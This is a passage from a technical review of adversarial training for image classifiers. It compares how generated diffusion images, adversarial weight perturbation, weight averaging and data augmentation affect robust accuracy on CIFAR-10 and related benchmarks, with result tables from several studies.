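With 100 million DDPM images, Gowal and colleagues reached 63.38% on WRN-28-10 and 66.10% on the much larger WRN-70-16, up from 60.73% and 63.58% with one million. They also trained five times as long, for 2,000 epochs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more images from that of longer training. A run of that length draws 100 million images in total, so it uses each generated image at most once on average.

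### Class-conditional EDM images

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept most of this recipe but replaced DDPM with EDM. They used a class-conditional version of EDM, which generates each image for a class the user specifies, so no classifier has to label the images afterwards.

For a set of one million images, they generated 500,000 per class, scored them with an ordinary classifier and kept the top 20%. For larger sets, they kept every image. They used a ratio of 0.3 with one million images and 0.2 with more. The exact ratio seems to matter little. With five million images, 0.2 beat 0.3 in three comparisons, but by only 0.05 to 0.20 points, and five repeated runs of one setting had a standard deviation of 0.12.

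With one million images, batches of 1,024 and 800 epochs, a WRN-28-10 reached 63.96% under AutoAttack. That is 3.2 points above the DDPM result for the same network, batch size and training length, and slightly above the 63.05% that Rebuffi and colleagues got from real external images. Some of the lead could come from other settings, such as label smoothing, which added about half a point in Wang and colleagues' tests.

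They also varied the number of denoising steps, which changes image quality without changing the generator. In 400-epoch runs, robust accuracy was 57.78% with 5-step images (FID 35.54), 62.81% with 10-step images (FID 2.48), and 63.35% with 20-step images (FID 1.82). It was 62.45% with 20-step images made without class conditioning (FID 1.96).

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call this recipe "arguably the most effective" remedy for robust overfitting so far, but they doubt that image quality is the main reason it works. They cite a finding that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones. By contrast, Wang and colleagues concluded that some generated images are hard to classify robustly, because robust accuracy on the training images fell as the generated set grew. Accuracy may have fallen simply because a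 network can't memorize a million images as thoroughly as 50,000.

The results above give some support to doubts about how much image quality matters. The 5-step EDM images led to higher robust accuracy than BigGAN's, despite having a much worse FID. But the two experiments used different training settings, and better images clearly helped in the step-count test, up to about 20 steps.

The generator's training data also matters. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64 by 64 pixel images taken from ImageNet. A WRN-28-10 reached 21.56% robust accuracy on it without generated images, and 23.40% with a million images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet. With an EDM trained on all of ImageNet, it reached 31.30%. Most of that larger gain presumably comes from the real images outside TinyImageNet that the generator learned from.

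### How many images it takes

Wang and colleagues then varied the number of generated images while keeping the rest of the training fixed, with a WRN-28-10, batches of 512 and 400 epochs. They chose the checkpoint with the highest PGD-40 accuracy on held-out training images. The accuracies below are under AutoAttack. The second column is calculated from the training schedule. For example, a 400-epoch run at a ratio of 0.3 draws 14 million generated images.

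| Generated images | Average uses of each | Best epoch | Best checkpoint (%) | Last checkpoint (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | +0.15 |
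| 5 million | 2.8 | 395 | 64.05 | 64.05 | 0.00 |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 396 | 64.19 | 64.28 | +0.09 |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 399 | 64.27 | 64.16 | −0.11 |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 | −0.02 |

Robust overfitting shrinks steadily as generated images are added and is gone by 500,000. The best epoch moves from 91 to the end of training, so early stopping no longer helps. Weight averaging can't be the reason, because the run without generated images also used it and still lost nine points to overfitting.

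The best checkpoint also improves, by 9.0 points with one million added images and 10.2 with 50 million. Added images therefore do more than prevent the late fall, because 4.6 of the 10.2 points come from increasing the number of images from 200,000 to 50 million, and the fall is already down to 0.8 points at 200,000.

Beyond one million images, the curve is nearly flat. Wang and colleagues think the network is too small to use so much data. The training schedule may be just as important, because the run draws only 14 million generated images and so never uses most of the set of 50 million. The step from one million to five million also changes both the size of the set and the filtering, because only the sets of up to one million went through the confidence filter.

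### Longer training

To see what a longer schedule would do, Wang and colleagues trained the same network on 20 million generated images for between 400 and 2,400 epochs, with batches of 2,048 and a ratio of 0.2. The accuracies are again under AutoAttack:

| Generated images | Epochs | Best checkpoint (%) | Last checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 54.57 | 44.89 |
| None | 800 | 53.13 | 44.58 |
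| 20 million | 400 | 63.69 | 63.84 |
| 20 million | 800 | 65.66 | 65.63 |
| 20 million | 1,200 | 66.31 | 66.60 |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 67.14 | 67.10 |
| 20 million | 2,000 | 67.22 | 67.17 |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31 | 67.30 |

Without generated images, doubling the training time lowered the best checkpoint's score by 1.4 points. With them, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised it by 3.6 points, and nearly all of that gain came by epoch 1,600. The same network gained a third as much when the number of images increased from one million to 50 million on the short schedule.

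In the short runs, the last checkpoint is slightly better than the one chosen as best, which suggests that training stopped too soon. Wang and colleagues call this "robust underfitting". The differences are only 0.15 points at 400 epochs and 0.29 at 1,200, hardly more than the variation between runs. The steady rise with longer training is much stronger evidence of underfitting.

These runs also rule out the simple explanation that robust overfitting comes from showing the network the same images too often. The network trains on each original image about 480 times in the 2,400-epoch run, but only 400 times in the 400-epoch run without generated images, where it loses 9.7 points by the end. Robust overfitting seems to depend on whether enough other images accompany the originals.

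The first row also helps check whether batch size affected the earlier DDPM comparison, where the runs with added data used larger batches. Without generated images, the best checkpoint scored 54.57% with a batch size of 2,048 and 54.37% with 512, so batch size probably explains little of the gain from DDPM images.

Larger networks make better use of large generated sets. WRN-70-16 went from 65.54% with one million EDM images to 70.69% with 50 million and longer training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied this more systematically. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, almost always using each image only once, and fitted the loss with the formula

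$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of images, and $B$ and $E$ depend on the FID of the images. The two fractions shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while $E$ is the loss that remains however large they get.

In a separate fit, they estimated how best to divide a growing compute budget between a larger network and more images. For ten times the compute, the estimated best split used only about 1.9 times as many images when the images were poor (FID 35.54), and about 2.7 times as many when they were good (FID 1.76). Their best network trained on 300 million generated images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack.

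### Two predictions for AWP

These results lead to two predictions about combining AWP with added images. One concerns the part of AWP's gain on the PreAct ResNet-18 that came from preventing the late fall in robust accuracy (7.7 points), and the other concerns the part already present at the best checkpoint (2.6 points).

The first prediction is that the larger part of AWP's gain, which comes from preventing a late fall in robust accuracy, should vanish with 500,000 or more good generated images. The images already prevent that fall, so AWP's gain should be about the same at the last checkpoint as at the best one. This follows almost directly, and could fail only if AWP caused a late fall of its own or if the added images were too few or too poor to stop overfitting.

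The evidence is mixed on the second prediction, which concerns AWP's gain at the best checkpoint. If that gain came mainly from making later training useful, it should shrink when images are added, because they also make later training useful. It could even turn negative, because AWP reduces the fit to the training images, which could hurt a network that already underfits them. However, Wang and colleagues found that images beyond the first 500,000 did little more to narrow the robust generalization gap, so AWP might still improve accuracy on new images by narrowing it further.

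## Direct comparisons with and without weight perturbation when images are added

Two groups have compared robust self-training (RST) with and without AWP on 500,000 external images. AWP raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.52 points in one comparison and 0.09 in the other, far less than the roughly three points it added to TRADES without extra images. The gain was about 2.5 points when other images were used only for pre-training.

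### One perturbation for both kinds of image

RST trains on original and external images together and uses the TRADES loss for both. Wu and colleagues write the combined loss as a sum:

$$\rho(\theta)=\rho_{\text{orig}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\rho_{\text{ext}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the average loss on the original images, the second is the average loss on the external ones, and λ sets how much the external images count. AWP treats this sum like any other adversarial loss, so it computes one weight perturbation for both kinds of image together. The training step is otherwise the usual one. Each layer moves along the gradient of the combined loss, which uses true labels for the original images and machine-assigned ones for the external images:

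$$v_l=\gamma\,\|\theta_l\|\,\frac{g_l^{\text{orig}}+\lambda\,g_l^{\text{ext}}}{\|g_l^{\text{orig}}+\lambda\,g_l^{\text{ext}}\|}$$

Here $g_l^{\text{orig}}$ and $g_l^{\text{ext}}$ are the gradients of the original and external losses in layer $l$.

The external images change the direction of the perturbation but not its size. Suppose a layer's weights may move by 0.05, λ is 1, the gradient from the original images is (0.4, 0) and the gradient from the external ones is (0, 0.3). The sum is (0.4, 0.3), so the perturbation is (0.04, 0.03). It raises the loss on the original images by about 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016, compared with 0.020 for a perturbation computed from those images alone. With external images in the batch, AWP therefore protects against the worst weight change for the mixture, which may raise the loss on the original images less. The two gradients are probably much better aligned in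 practice than in this example.

Generated images would fit into the same procedure. Only the weights of the two terms would change, for example to 0.3 for the original images and 0.7 for the generated ones.

### RST with and without AWP

Wu and colleagues used a WRN-28-10 for RST and set γ to 0.005. Yu and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the same kind of network. The table gives percent accuracy at the best checkpoints, first without AWP and then with it.

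| Test | Wu and colleagues | Change | Yu and colleagues | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.69 → 88.25 | −1.44 | 89.88 → 88.01 | −1.87 |
| FGSM | 69.60 → 67.94 | −1.66 | 70.08 → 68.00 | −2.08 |
| PGD-20 | 62.60 → 63.73 | +1.13 | 62.40 → 63.67 | +1.27 |
| PGD-100 | 62.22 → 63.58 | +1.36 | 62.08 → 63.50 | +1.42 |
| CW | 60.47 → 61.62 | +1.15 | 61.14 → 60.55 | −0.59 |
| SPSA | 67.60 → 68.72 | +1.12 | – | – |
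| AutoAttack | 59.53 → 60.05 | +0.52 | 59.71 → 59.80 | +0.09 |

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a weak attack that takes a single step of the full permitted size. SPSA estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of computing them directly.

With added images, AWP lowered the clean accuracy of RST by 1.4 to 1.9 points. It also lowered accuracy under the weakest attack, but raised it under PGD. Without added images, AWP raised the accuracy of TRADES in all of these tests, in both laboratories, though only slightly on clean images.

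The choice of attack strongly affects how much of AWP's gain seems to remain when images are added. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, AWP added 2.94 points to TRADES and 1.13 to RST under PGD-20, so 38% of the gain remained. The share for Yu and colleagues is 40%. Under AutoAttack, the shares are 17% and 3%, respectively. The AutoAttack results don't support the conclusion from PGD that AWP still adds more than a point with external data.

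Under the CW attack, one group found a gain of 1.15 points and the other a loss of 0.59. They may have run the attack with different settings. Wu and colleagues specify 100 steps, while Yu and colleagues don't give a number. AutoAttack is the better basis for comparing the two groups' results because its settings are fixed.

### The baseline in the first comparison

The 0.52-point gain is less reliable than it looks, because Wu and colleagues probably didn't train their baseline RST network themselves. The baseline's clean accuracy of 89.69% matches the figure that *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2022) lists for the WRN-28-10 of Carmon and colleagues, who introduced RST. Its AutoAttack accuracy of 59.53% matches what Croce and Hein measured for RST.

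The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Clean accuracy varied by about 0.36 points, or 36 test images, between repeated RST runs by Yu and colleagues. With that much variation, a newly trained network would classify exactly as many images correctly as the released one in at most about one of ninety tries.

The comparison therefore seems to be between a network that Wu and colleagues trained with AWP and one that Carmon and colleagues trained without it. The apparent gain from AWP would then include the effect of any other difference between the two training runs. The AutoAttack baseline for TRADES probably has the same problem, but a small mismatch matters much less for a gain of 3.09 points than for one of 0.52.

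Wu and colleagues report that the standard deviation over five runs was below 0.40 for every figure in their comparison. If each AutoAttack figure varied by as much as 0.4 and the baseline was a single network, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.44, and a gain of 0.52 could easily be chance. The true variation is probably much smaller. Yu and colleagues give AutoAttack spreads of 0.04 to 0.11 for all nine methods they trained on wide networks. A gain of half a point is much larger than those spreads, so differences in the training setup are a more likely source of error than chance.

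### The second comparison

Yu and colleagues appear to have trained both networks themselves, since they report a spread for their RST baseline and its accuracy differs from that of the released network. Under AutoAttack, the baseline scored 59.71 ± 0.10% and RST with AWP scored 59.80 ± 0.08%. The difference of 0.09 points amounts to nine test images and is smaller than the variation between runs.

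This result deserves more weight than the first because the two networks are better matched. However, Yu and colleagues were proposing a rival to AWP, so they had less reason to get the best results from it. Their AWP figures are lower than the originals by 0.25 points for RST and 0.85 for TRADES. But even the original RST-AWP figure, 60.05%, is only 0.34 points above their RST baseline. The AutoAttack gain from AWP with 500,000 external images is therefore probably between zero and half a point.

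The same experiments show how far the two methods are from adding up:

| AutoAttack accuracy (%) | No added images | 500,000 external |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, without AWP | 53.08 | 59.53 |
| Wu and colleagues, with AWP | 56.17 | 60.05 |
| Yu and colleagues, without AWP | 52.64 | 59.71 |
| Yu and colleagues, with AWP | 55.32 | 59.80 |

In the second experiment, AWP alone added 2.68 points and the external images alone added 7.07. If the gains were independent, the two together would have added 9.75 points and reached 62.39%, but they added 7.16. The shortfall was 2.59 points, compared with 2.57 in the first experiment. Both shortfalls are nearly as large as the gain from AWP alone, so a network that already trains on the external images gains almost nothing further from AWP.

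The columns also differ in network, since both groups used a WRN-34-10 without added images and a shallower WRN-28-10 with them. The shallower network probably makes the gain from the images look slightly smaller than it is. It could also affect the gain from AWP, but the pre-training results below show that AWP can work well on a WRN-28-10.

These results are relevant to the prediction that AWP's gain at the best checkpoint would shrink once images are added, because both groups report best checkpoints. They don't test the prediction that the much larger gain at the last checkpoint would also disappear, because neither group gives last-checkpoint figures for RST.

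### A more selective weight perturbation

Yu and colleagues' own version of AWP, which computes the weight perturbation only from images with a loss below 1.7, also gave only a small gain on RST. It raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.65 points, from 59.71% to 60.36%. On TRADES without added images, it raised accuracy by 4.56 points, from 52.64% to 57.20%.

The more selective method also lost about 86% of its gain when external images were added. On RST, it still beat AWP by 0.56 points under AutoAttack and 0.86 points in clean accuracy. Its remaining gain of 0.65 points is several times the spread between runs. This is the best evidence that some form of weight perturbation can still help with this much external data, although clean accuracy was a point lower than with RST alone.

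If Yu and colleagues are right that perturbing the weights on images with a large loss can reduce robustness, the problem should be worse for RST, because the machine-assigned labels of its external images are sometimes wrong and mislabeled images tend to have a large loss. Standard AWP includes these images in the perturbation, while the selective version leaves most of them out. However, no experiment has separated mislabeled images from correctly labeled ones, and the selective version's lead over AWP was larger with TRADES (1.88 points), where all labels were correct, than with RST.

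### Pre-training on other images

Wu and colleagues also tested AWP when the added images were used for pretraining. Following a method by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, they fine-tuned a pretrained network on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs at a low learning rate of 0.001. They again used a WRN-28-10 and γ = 0.005.

Here AWP raised AutoAttack accuracy from 54.92% to 57.39%, a gain of 2.47 points, and clean accuracy from 87.89% to 88.33%. The AutoAttack baseline may again come from the leaderboard, but accuracy also rose, by at least three points, under each of the other five attacks, including 4.03 points under PGD-20 and 3.33 under CW.

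AWP worked in this comparison with the same WRN-28-10 and γ of 0.005 as in the RST comparison, which helps to rule out both as explanations for the small gain with RST. The result also shows that using added images somewhere in training does not by itself make AWP redundant.

In RST, half of every batch is external throughout training, whereas in fine-tuning, every batch comes from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and the other images affect only the starting point. The fine-tuned network can therefore probably still overfit the small dataset, which leaves overfitting for AWP to prevent. This fits the finding in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) that robust overfitting disappears when external images are part of adversarial training itself.

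Wu and colleagues don't give last-checkpoint accuracy for the fine-tuned networks, so there is no direct evidence for this reading. Fifty epochs at a low learning rate might cause little overfitting. Alternatively, AWP may help more when the baseline is weaker, and the pre-trained network started 4.6 points below RST. Fine-tuning the same pre-trained network on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and external images would help separate the two explanations. If the AWP gain fell to half a point, the images in the batches would be responsible, although the baseline would probably rise too.

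AWP didn't make pre-training as effective as RST. Even with AWP, the fine-tuned network was 2.1 points less robust than RST without AWP. It was only 1.2 points more robust than TRADES with AWP, which used no extra images.

### Clean accuracy and losses under attack

AutoAttack accuracy is clean accuracy minus the share of all images that the network classifies correctly before the attack but not after it. The table splits the effect of AWP into the changes in these two quantities, in percentage points. A negative number in the last column means that the attack succeeded on fewer images with AWP.

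| Source | Training | Added images | Network | γ | Clean | AutoAttack | Lost to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | TRADES | None | WRN-34-10 | 0.005 | +0.71 | +3.09 | −2.38 |
| Yu and colleagues | TRADES | None | WRN-34-10 | 0.005 | +0.13 | +2.68 | −2.55 |
| Wu and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Pre-training only | WRN-28-10 | 0.005 | +0.44 | +2.47 | −2.03 |
| Wu and colleagues | RST | 500,000 external | WRN-28-10 | 0.005 | −1.44 | +0.52 | −1.96 |
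| Yu and colleagues | RST | 500,000 external | WRN-28-10 | 0.005 | −1.87 | +0.09 | −1.96 |

AWP reduced the share of images lost to the attack (last column) by about two points with external images and about two and a half without them, a surprisingly small difference. Its effect on clean accuracy changed more. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, the AutoAttack gain from AWP was 2.59 points smaller with RST than with TRADES. Clean accuracy accounts for 2.00 of those points, and the smaller reduction in losses to the attack accounts for the other 0.59. The split for Wu and colleagues is similar, though less reliable because their TRADES row probably mixes figures from two baseline networks.

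In the last row, AWP leaves 187 fewer of the 10,000 test images correct without an attack and only 9 more correct under attack. Without added images, it gained TRADES 268 images under attack and 13 without one. The last column improves in the last row because 196 fewer images are lost to the attack, but this does not show that AWP protects images just as well with external data and that the loss of clean accuracy is a separate side effect. The images that AWP causes the network to misclassify may be mostly ones that the attack would have changed anyway, and these no longer count as lost to the attack even though they have not become robust.

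For someone choosing a network, the RST result of Yu and colleagues is therefore a poor trade-off. That of Wu and colleagues is questionable, because the network classifies 144 fewer images correctly when they are clean and 52 more when they are attacked.

### Settings that neither group adjusted for the added images

Both groups used the γ of 0.005 that had worked without added images, and neither reports trying smaller values with RST. A lower γ might recover some of the clean accuracy and leave a small gain in robustness, so AWP may help more than the published results show.

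The TRADES weight β matters for the same reason. Raising β also trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy, and it costs no extra training time. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) includes a useful yardstick. In that study, a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 and one million DDPM images, using TRADES with squared error in place of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

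| β | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.28 | 60.13 |
| 3 | 88.60 | 60.89 |
| 4 | 87.89 | 61.11 |
| 5 | 87.19 | 61.05 |
| 6 | 86.64 | 60.78 |

Raising β from 2 to 4 lowered clean accuracy by 1.39 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.98 points. This is a better trade-off than AWP gave with RST in either laboratory. Beyond β = 4, both accuracies fell.

The images and the loss differ from those of RST, so the exact numbers don't apply to it. But they show why a comparison at a single β can mislead. If AWP and a higher β have similar effects, a network with AWP might do best at a lower β than one without it. A fair test would tune β separately for each network and compare their robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy. In that test, AWP's gain with RST could be larger or smaller than the reported half point.

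Small details of the code could also produce a gain of a few tenths of a point. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that, of two setups in the original AWP code, plain adversarial training with AWP was more robust under the one intended for TRADES. That setup leaves the images unstandardized (not rescaled to a common mean and spread) and turns AWP on only after ten epochs.

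### Generated images

Matched comparisons, in which two runs differ only in AWP, are harder to find for generated images. None of the three closest studies reports one, though a less prominent paper or a code repository may. The RST comparisons cover only one amount of external data, 500,000 images, so they can't show how the gain from AWP changes as images are added.

Yang and colleagues trained networks on 500,000 external images and on one million DDPM images, but they tested AWP in a separate experiment on a ResNet-18, for which they mention no added data. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* used DDPM images with weight averaging and included AWP only as an earlier result for comparison. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* describes AWP and DDPM images as separate additions to its new loss, each with its own settings.

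These studies allow a rough comparison between AWP alone and added images alone. On a ResNet-18, Yang and colleagues measured 49.56% accuracy under AutoAttack for TRADES with AWP. The RST recipe without AWP reached 52.82% with a million DDPM images and 53.16% with 500,000 external images. Accuracy on this small network was over three points higher with added images than with AWP, although other training settings may also have differed.

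*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* lists wider networks from Wu and colleagues and from Rebuffi and colleagues, again under AutoAttack:

| Dataset and attack limit | AWP, no generated images, WRN-34-10 (%) | 1 million DDPM images, no AWP, WRN-28-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per color value | 56.17 | 60.73 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ limit of 128/255 | 73.66 | 77.37 |
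| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per color value | 28.86 | 30.81 |

The network with DDPM images was more robust in all three cases, even though it was shallower. It also had weight averaging, larger batches and four times as many epochs, so the gain can't be attributed to the images alone. Its robust accuracy was 4.6 points higher on CIFAR-10 but only 2.0 points higher on CIFAR-100, where the network with AWP had higher clean accuracy (60.38% against 59.18%). If AWP still helps noticeably with a million generated images, the benefit is more likely to show on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

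The RST result is the best available guide to what AWP would add on CIFAR-10 with generated images. A million good generated images stop robust overfitting just as external images do, which suggests a similarly small gain of half a point or less. This estimate is uncertain because the training recipes differ in ways that could affect the gain. Generated images usually make up 70% or 80% of each batch, compared with half for RST. Runs with generated images are also longer and use weight averaging, which neither RST comparison lists among its settings. Weight averaging could make the gain from AWP even smaller.

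Five repeated runs by Wang and colleagues with five million EDM images had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. With five runs for each method and a similar spread, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.08, so a true gain as small as 0.2 points would probably be detectable.

A gain that small would also have to justify the roughly 8% that AWP adds to training time, which could instead be spent training longer when generated images are plentiful. Wang and colleagues, using 20 million EDM images, raised AutoAttack accuracy by almost two points by going from 400 to 800 epochs. If each doubling adds that much, 8% more training adds about 0.2 points, and AWP would have to add more than that to be the better use of the time. At 1,600 epochs or more, where longer training brought only another 0.2 points in all, a small AWP gain would be easier to justify.

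## Weight averaging, augmentation and other regularizers in the same recipe

AWP is a regularizer, a change to training that keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely. Recipes for generated images usually include other regularizers, such as weight averaging and label smoothing, so AWP has to add robustness beyond what these and the added images provide. Even without added images, it raises accuracy under AutoAttack by only about half a point on a wide network that already uses weight averaging and strong augmentation. Most other regularizers tested both with and without added images also lose much of their benefit when the training set grows, though some keep part of it.

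### How weight averaging works

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's weights and, after every training step, moves it slightly toward the current ones:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Training updates the weights $\theta$ as usual, but researchers test their average $\theta'$ instead. The average has no influence on training, so it requires little more than the memory for a second copy of the weights. It reaches back roughly 1/(1 − τ) steps, where τ is the decay rate. Rebuffi and colleagues used τ = 0.999 without added images, or about 1,000 steps (ten epochs at their batch size). With added images they used 0.995, or about 200 steps (four epochs).

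One explanation for the gain is that the averaged weights lie where the adversarial loss is flatter, which is also the aim of AWP. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* gives another, that averaging weights is a cheap way to average predictions. Let $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ be snapshots from one training run and $w_1, w_2, \dots$ their shares in the average, which sum to 1. If the network's output $f$ changes roughly linearly with the weights in that region, then

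$$f\Big(x;\,\sum_i w_i\theta_i\Big)\;\approx\;\sum_i w_i\,f(x;\,\theta_i)$$

Averaging predictions helps when the snapshots are about equally good but make different mistakes. Three snapshots from late in one run, 2,000 steps apart, had almost the same robust accuracy (53.17%, 53.06% and 52.93%), but on the 10,000 test images each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks also raised robust accuracy, from 54.44% to 55.69%.

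If this account is right, weight averaging should help more when robust overfitting is mild, because the later snapshots are still worth including. Results from the same experiments mostly fit this prediction. On WRN-28-10, weight averaging added 0.78 points with standard cropping, where the network overfits, and 3.14 points with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image onto another and prevents the late drop in robust accuracy. The best decay rate was also lower with standard cropping, at 0.9925, which limits the average to little more than one epoch.

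Other results don't fit so well. With no augmentation, where overfitting should be worst, weight averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%, the largest of these gains. *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023) used the same kind of averaging on a PreAct ResNet-18 and found no clear link between overfitting and the gain from averaging. Averaging added 0.97 points with standard augmentation, where accuracy fell by almost six points late in training, and 0.42 points with TrivialAugment, where accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

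In the result most relevant to AWP, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with 500,000 external images, which removed robust overfitting, and weight averaging still raised robust accuracy under PGD-40. They report this as a training curve rather than a measured AutoAttack gain, but it shows that a method associated with flatness can help even when robust overfitting is absent.

### AWP with augmentation and weight averaging

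Li and Spratling also tested AWP with weight averaging and a strong augmentation called IDBH, using only the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. IDBH may flip each image, move a cropped region to a random place in the frame, change the image's color or shape, and erase a patch. The aim is to vary the images as much as possible without making them too hard to classify.

They define hardness as a ratio of two robust accuracies, both for a network that trained without augmentation:

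$$\text{hardness}=\frac{\text{robust accuracy on the plain test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on the augmented test images}}$$

If that network scores 50% on plain images and 40% on augmented ones, the hardness is 1.25. In their experiments, moderately hard augmentation reduced robust overfitting and raised robust accuracy, but usually lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Increasing the hardness beyond a certain point lowered both accuracies. More variety at the same hardness generally improved both.

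The results below are for a PreAct ResNet-18, in percent, with the milder of two IDBH versions. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack.

| Augmentation | Added regularizers | Clean, best checkpoint | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 82.50 | 48.21 | 42.46 |
| Standard | Weight averaging | 79.22 | 49.18 | 42.93 |
| Standard | AWP | 83.33 | 50.57 | 49.95 |
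| IDBH | None | 84.98 | 50.34 | 48.94 |
| IDBH | Weight averaging | 84.18 | 51.73 | 49.88 |
| IDBH | AWP | 82.98 | 52.27 | 52.21 |
| IDBH | Both | 83.42 | 52.46 | 52.52 |

The gains from AWP and IDBH are almost additive. At the best checkpoint, AWP alone gained 2.36 points over standard augmentation and IDBH alone gained 2.13. Combining them gained 4.06 points, compared with the 4.49 expected if the gains were fully additive. This comparison may be less precise than it looks, because the results for older methods come from several sources.

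The overlap between AWP and weight averaging is much larger. Starting from IDBH, AWP alone added 1.93 points of robust accuracy and weight averaging alone added 1.39, but together they added only 2.12. AWP therefore added 0.73 points on top of weight averaging, and weight averaging added only 0.19 on top of AWP. If a recipe can include only one of them, AWP gives higher robust accuracy here, while weight averaging gives higher clean accuracy and takes less computation.

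On the larger WRN-34-10, adding AWP to IDBH and weight averaging raised the best checkpoint's accuracy from 57.70% to 58.16%. The gain was larger at the last checkpoint, from 54.10% to 58.13%, because the network without AWP still overfitted. AWP therefore remains a good way to avoid the need for early stopping in this recipe, but it adds little to the accuracy of a well-chosen checkpoint.

That half point is close to the larger of AWP's two measured gains with RST, so the gain can shrink to this size without a large amount of data. If added images and weight averaging mostly remove the same part of the gain, using both may not shrink it much further.

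Other methods against robust overfitting do about as well as AWP when used alone. Li and Spratling compare six methods on the PreAct ResNet-18, including AWP, the stronger version of IDBH and two that soften the training labels. The best checkpoints from all six score between 49.05% and 50.74%, compared with 48.21% for plain adversarial training. The methods may still work in different ways, and the combination of AWP and IDBH shows that the gains from some of them can add up.

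A study can also combine augmentation with AWP without measuring what AWP contributes. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) adds a new augmentation method to its base algorithm, TRADES with AWP. A gain over that base is the effect of augmentation when AWP is already in use. Measuring the effect of AWP would require keeping the augmentation and removing the weight perturbation.

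### CutMix with and without added images

Researchers have tested the same augmentation with and without several kinds of added images, so in this respect the evidence on augmentation is better than the evidence on AWP. The table gives the percentage-point change in robust accuracy when Rebuffi and colleagues replaced standard cropping with CutMix. All the networks used weight averaging.

| Dataset and attack limit | Network | No added images | 1 million DDPM images | 500,000 external images |
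|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | +3.06 | 0.00 | −0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | +2.90 | +0.62 | +0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 128/255 | WRN-28-10 | +3.56 | +1.32 | – |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 128/255 | WRN-70-16 | +2.16 | +2.07 | – |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | +1.75 | +1.62 | – |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | +2.62 | +1.35 | – |
| SVHN, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | +0.49 | +0.19 | – |

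On CIFAR-10 with the usual attack limit, CutMix's three-point gain on WRN-28-10 disappeared when DDPM images were added and became a loss with external ones. Rebuffi and colleagues think that the external images are more useful than the CutMix images, and that the network was too small to benefit from CutMix as well. Results on the larger network support this, because CutMix still added about 0.6 or 0.7 points there with either kind of added image. Both gains are not much larger than the variation between runs, which was 0.39 points for standard cropping and 0.24 for CutMix on the smaller network without added images, but their agreement makes them more believable.

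CutMix also helps less once better images are available. In a nearest-neighbor test like the one for generators, the closest match to a CutMix image was a training image 84% of the time and a test image 4% of the time. For DDPM images, the shares were 22% and 20%. CutMix images thus stay close to the training images, while DDPM images are about equally close to training images and unseen test images.

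On CIFAR-100, by contrast, CutMix still added 1.62 points on WRN-28-10 with a million DDPM images, compared with 1.75 without them. This may be because a million images provide only 10,000 per class on CIFAR-100, compared with 100,000 on CIFAR-10, although the quality of the generated images may also have mattered. If AWP follows the same pattern, tests on CIFAR-10 alone will understate its value on datasets with fewer images per class.

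### Six augmentations with EDM images

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a million EDM images, training a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with each of six augmentations. None beat standard cropping and flipping, which reached 63.35% under AutoAttack:

| Augmentation | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Change in AutoAttack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping | 91.12 | 63.35 | – |
| Cutout | 91.25 | 63.30 | −0.05 |
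| IDBH | 91.08 | 63.24 | −0.11 |
| RandAugment | 91.14 | 63.12 | −0.23 |
| AutoAugment | 91.23 | 62.86 | −0.49 |
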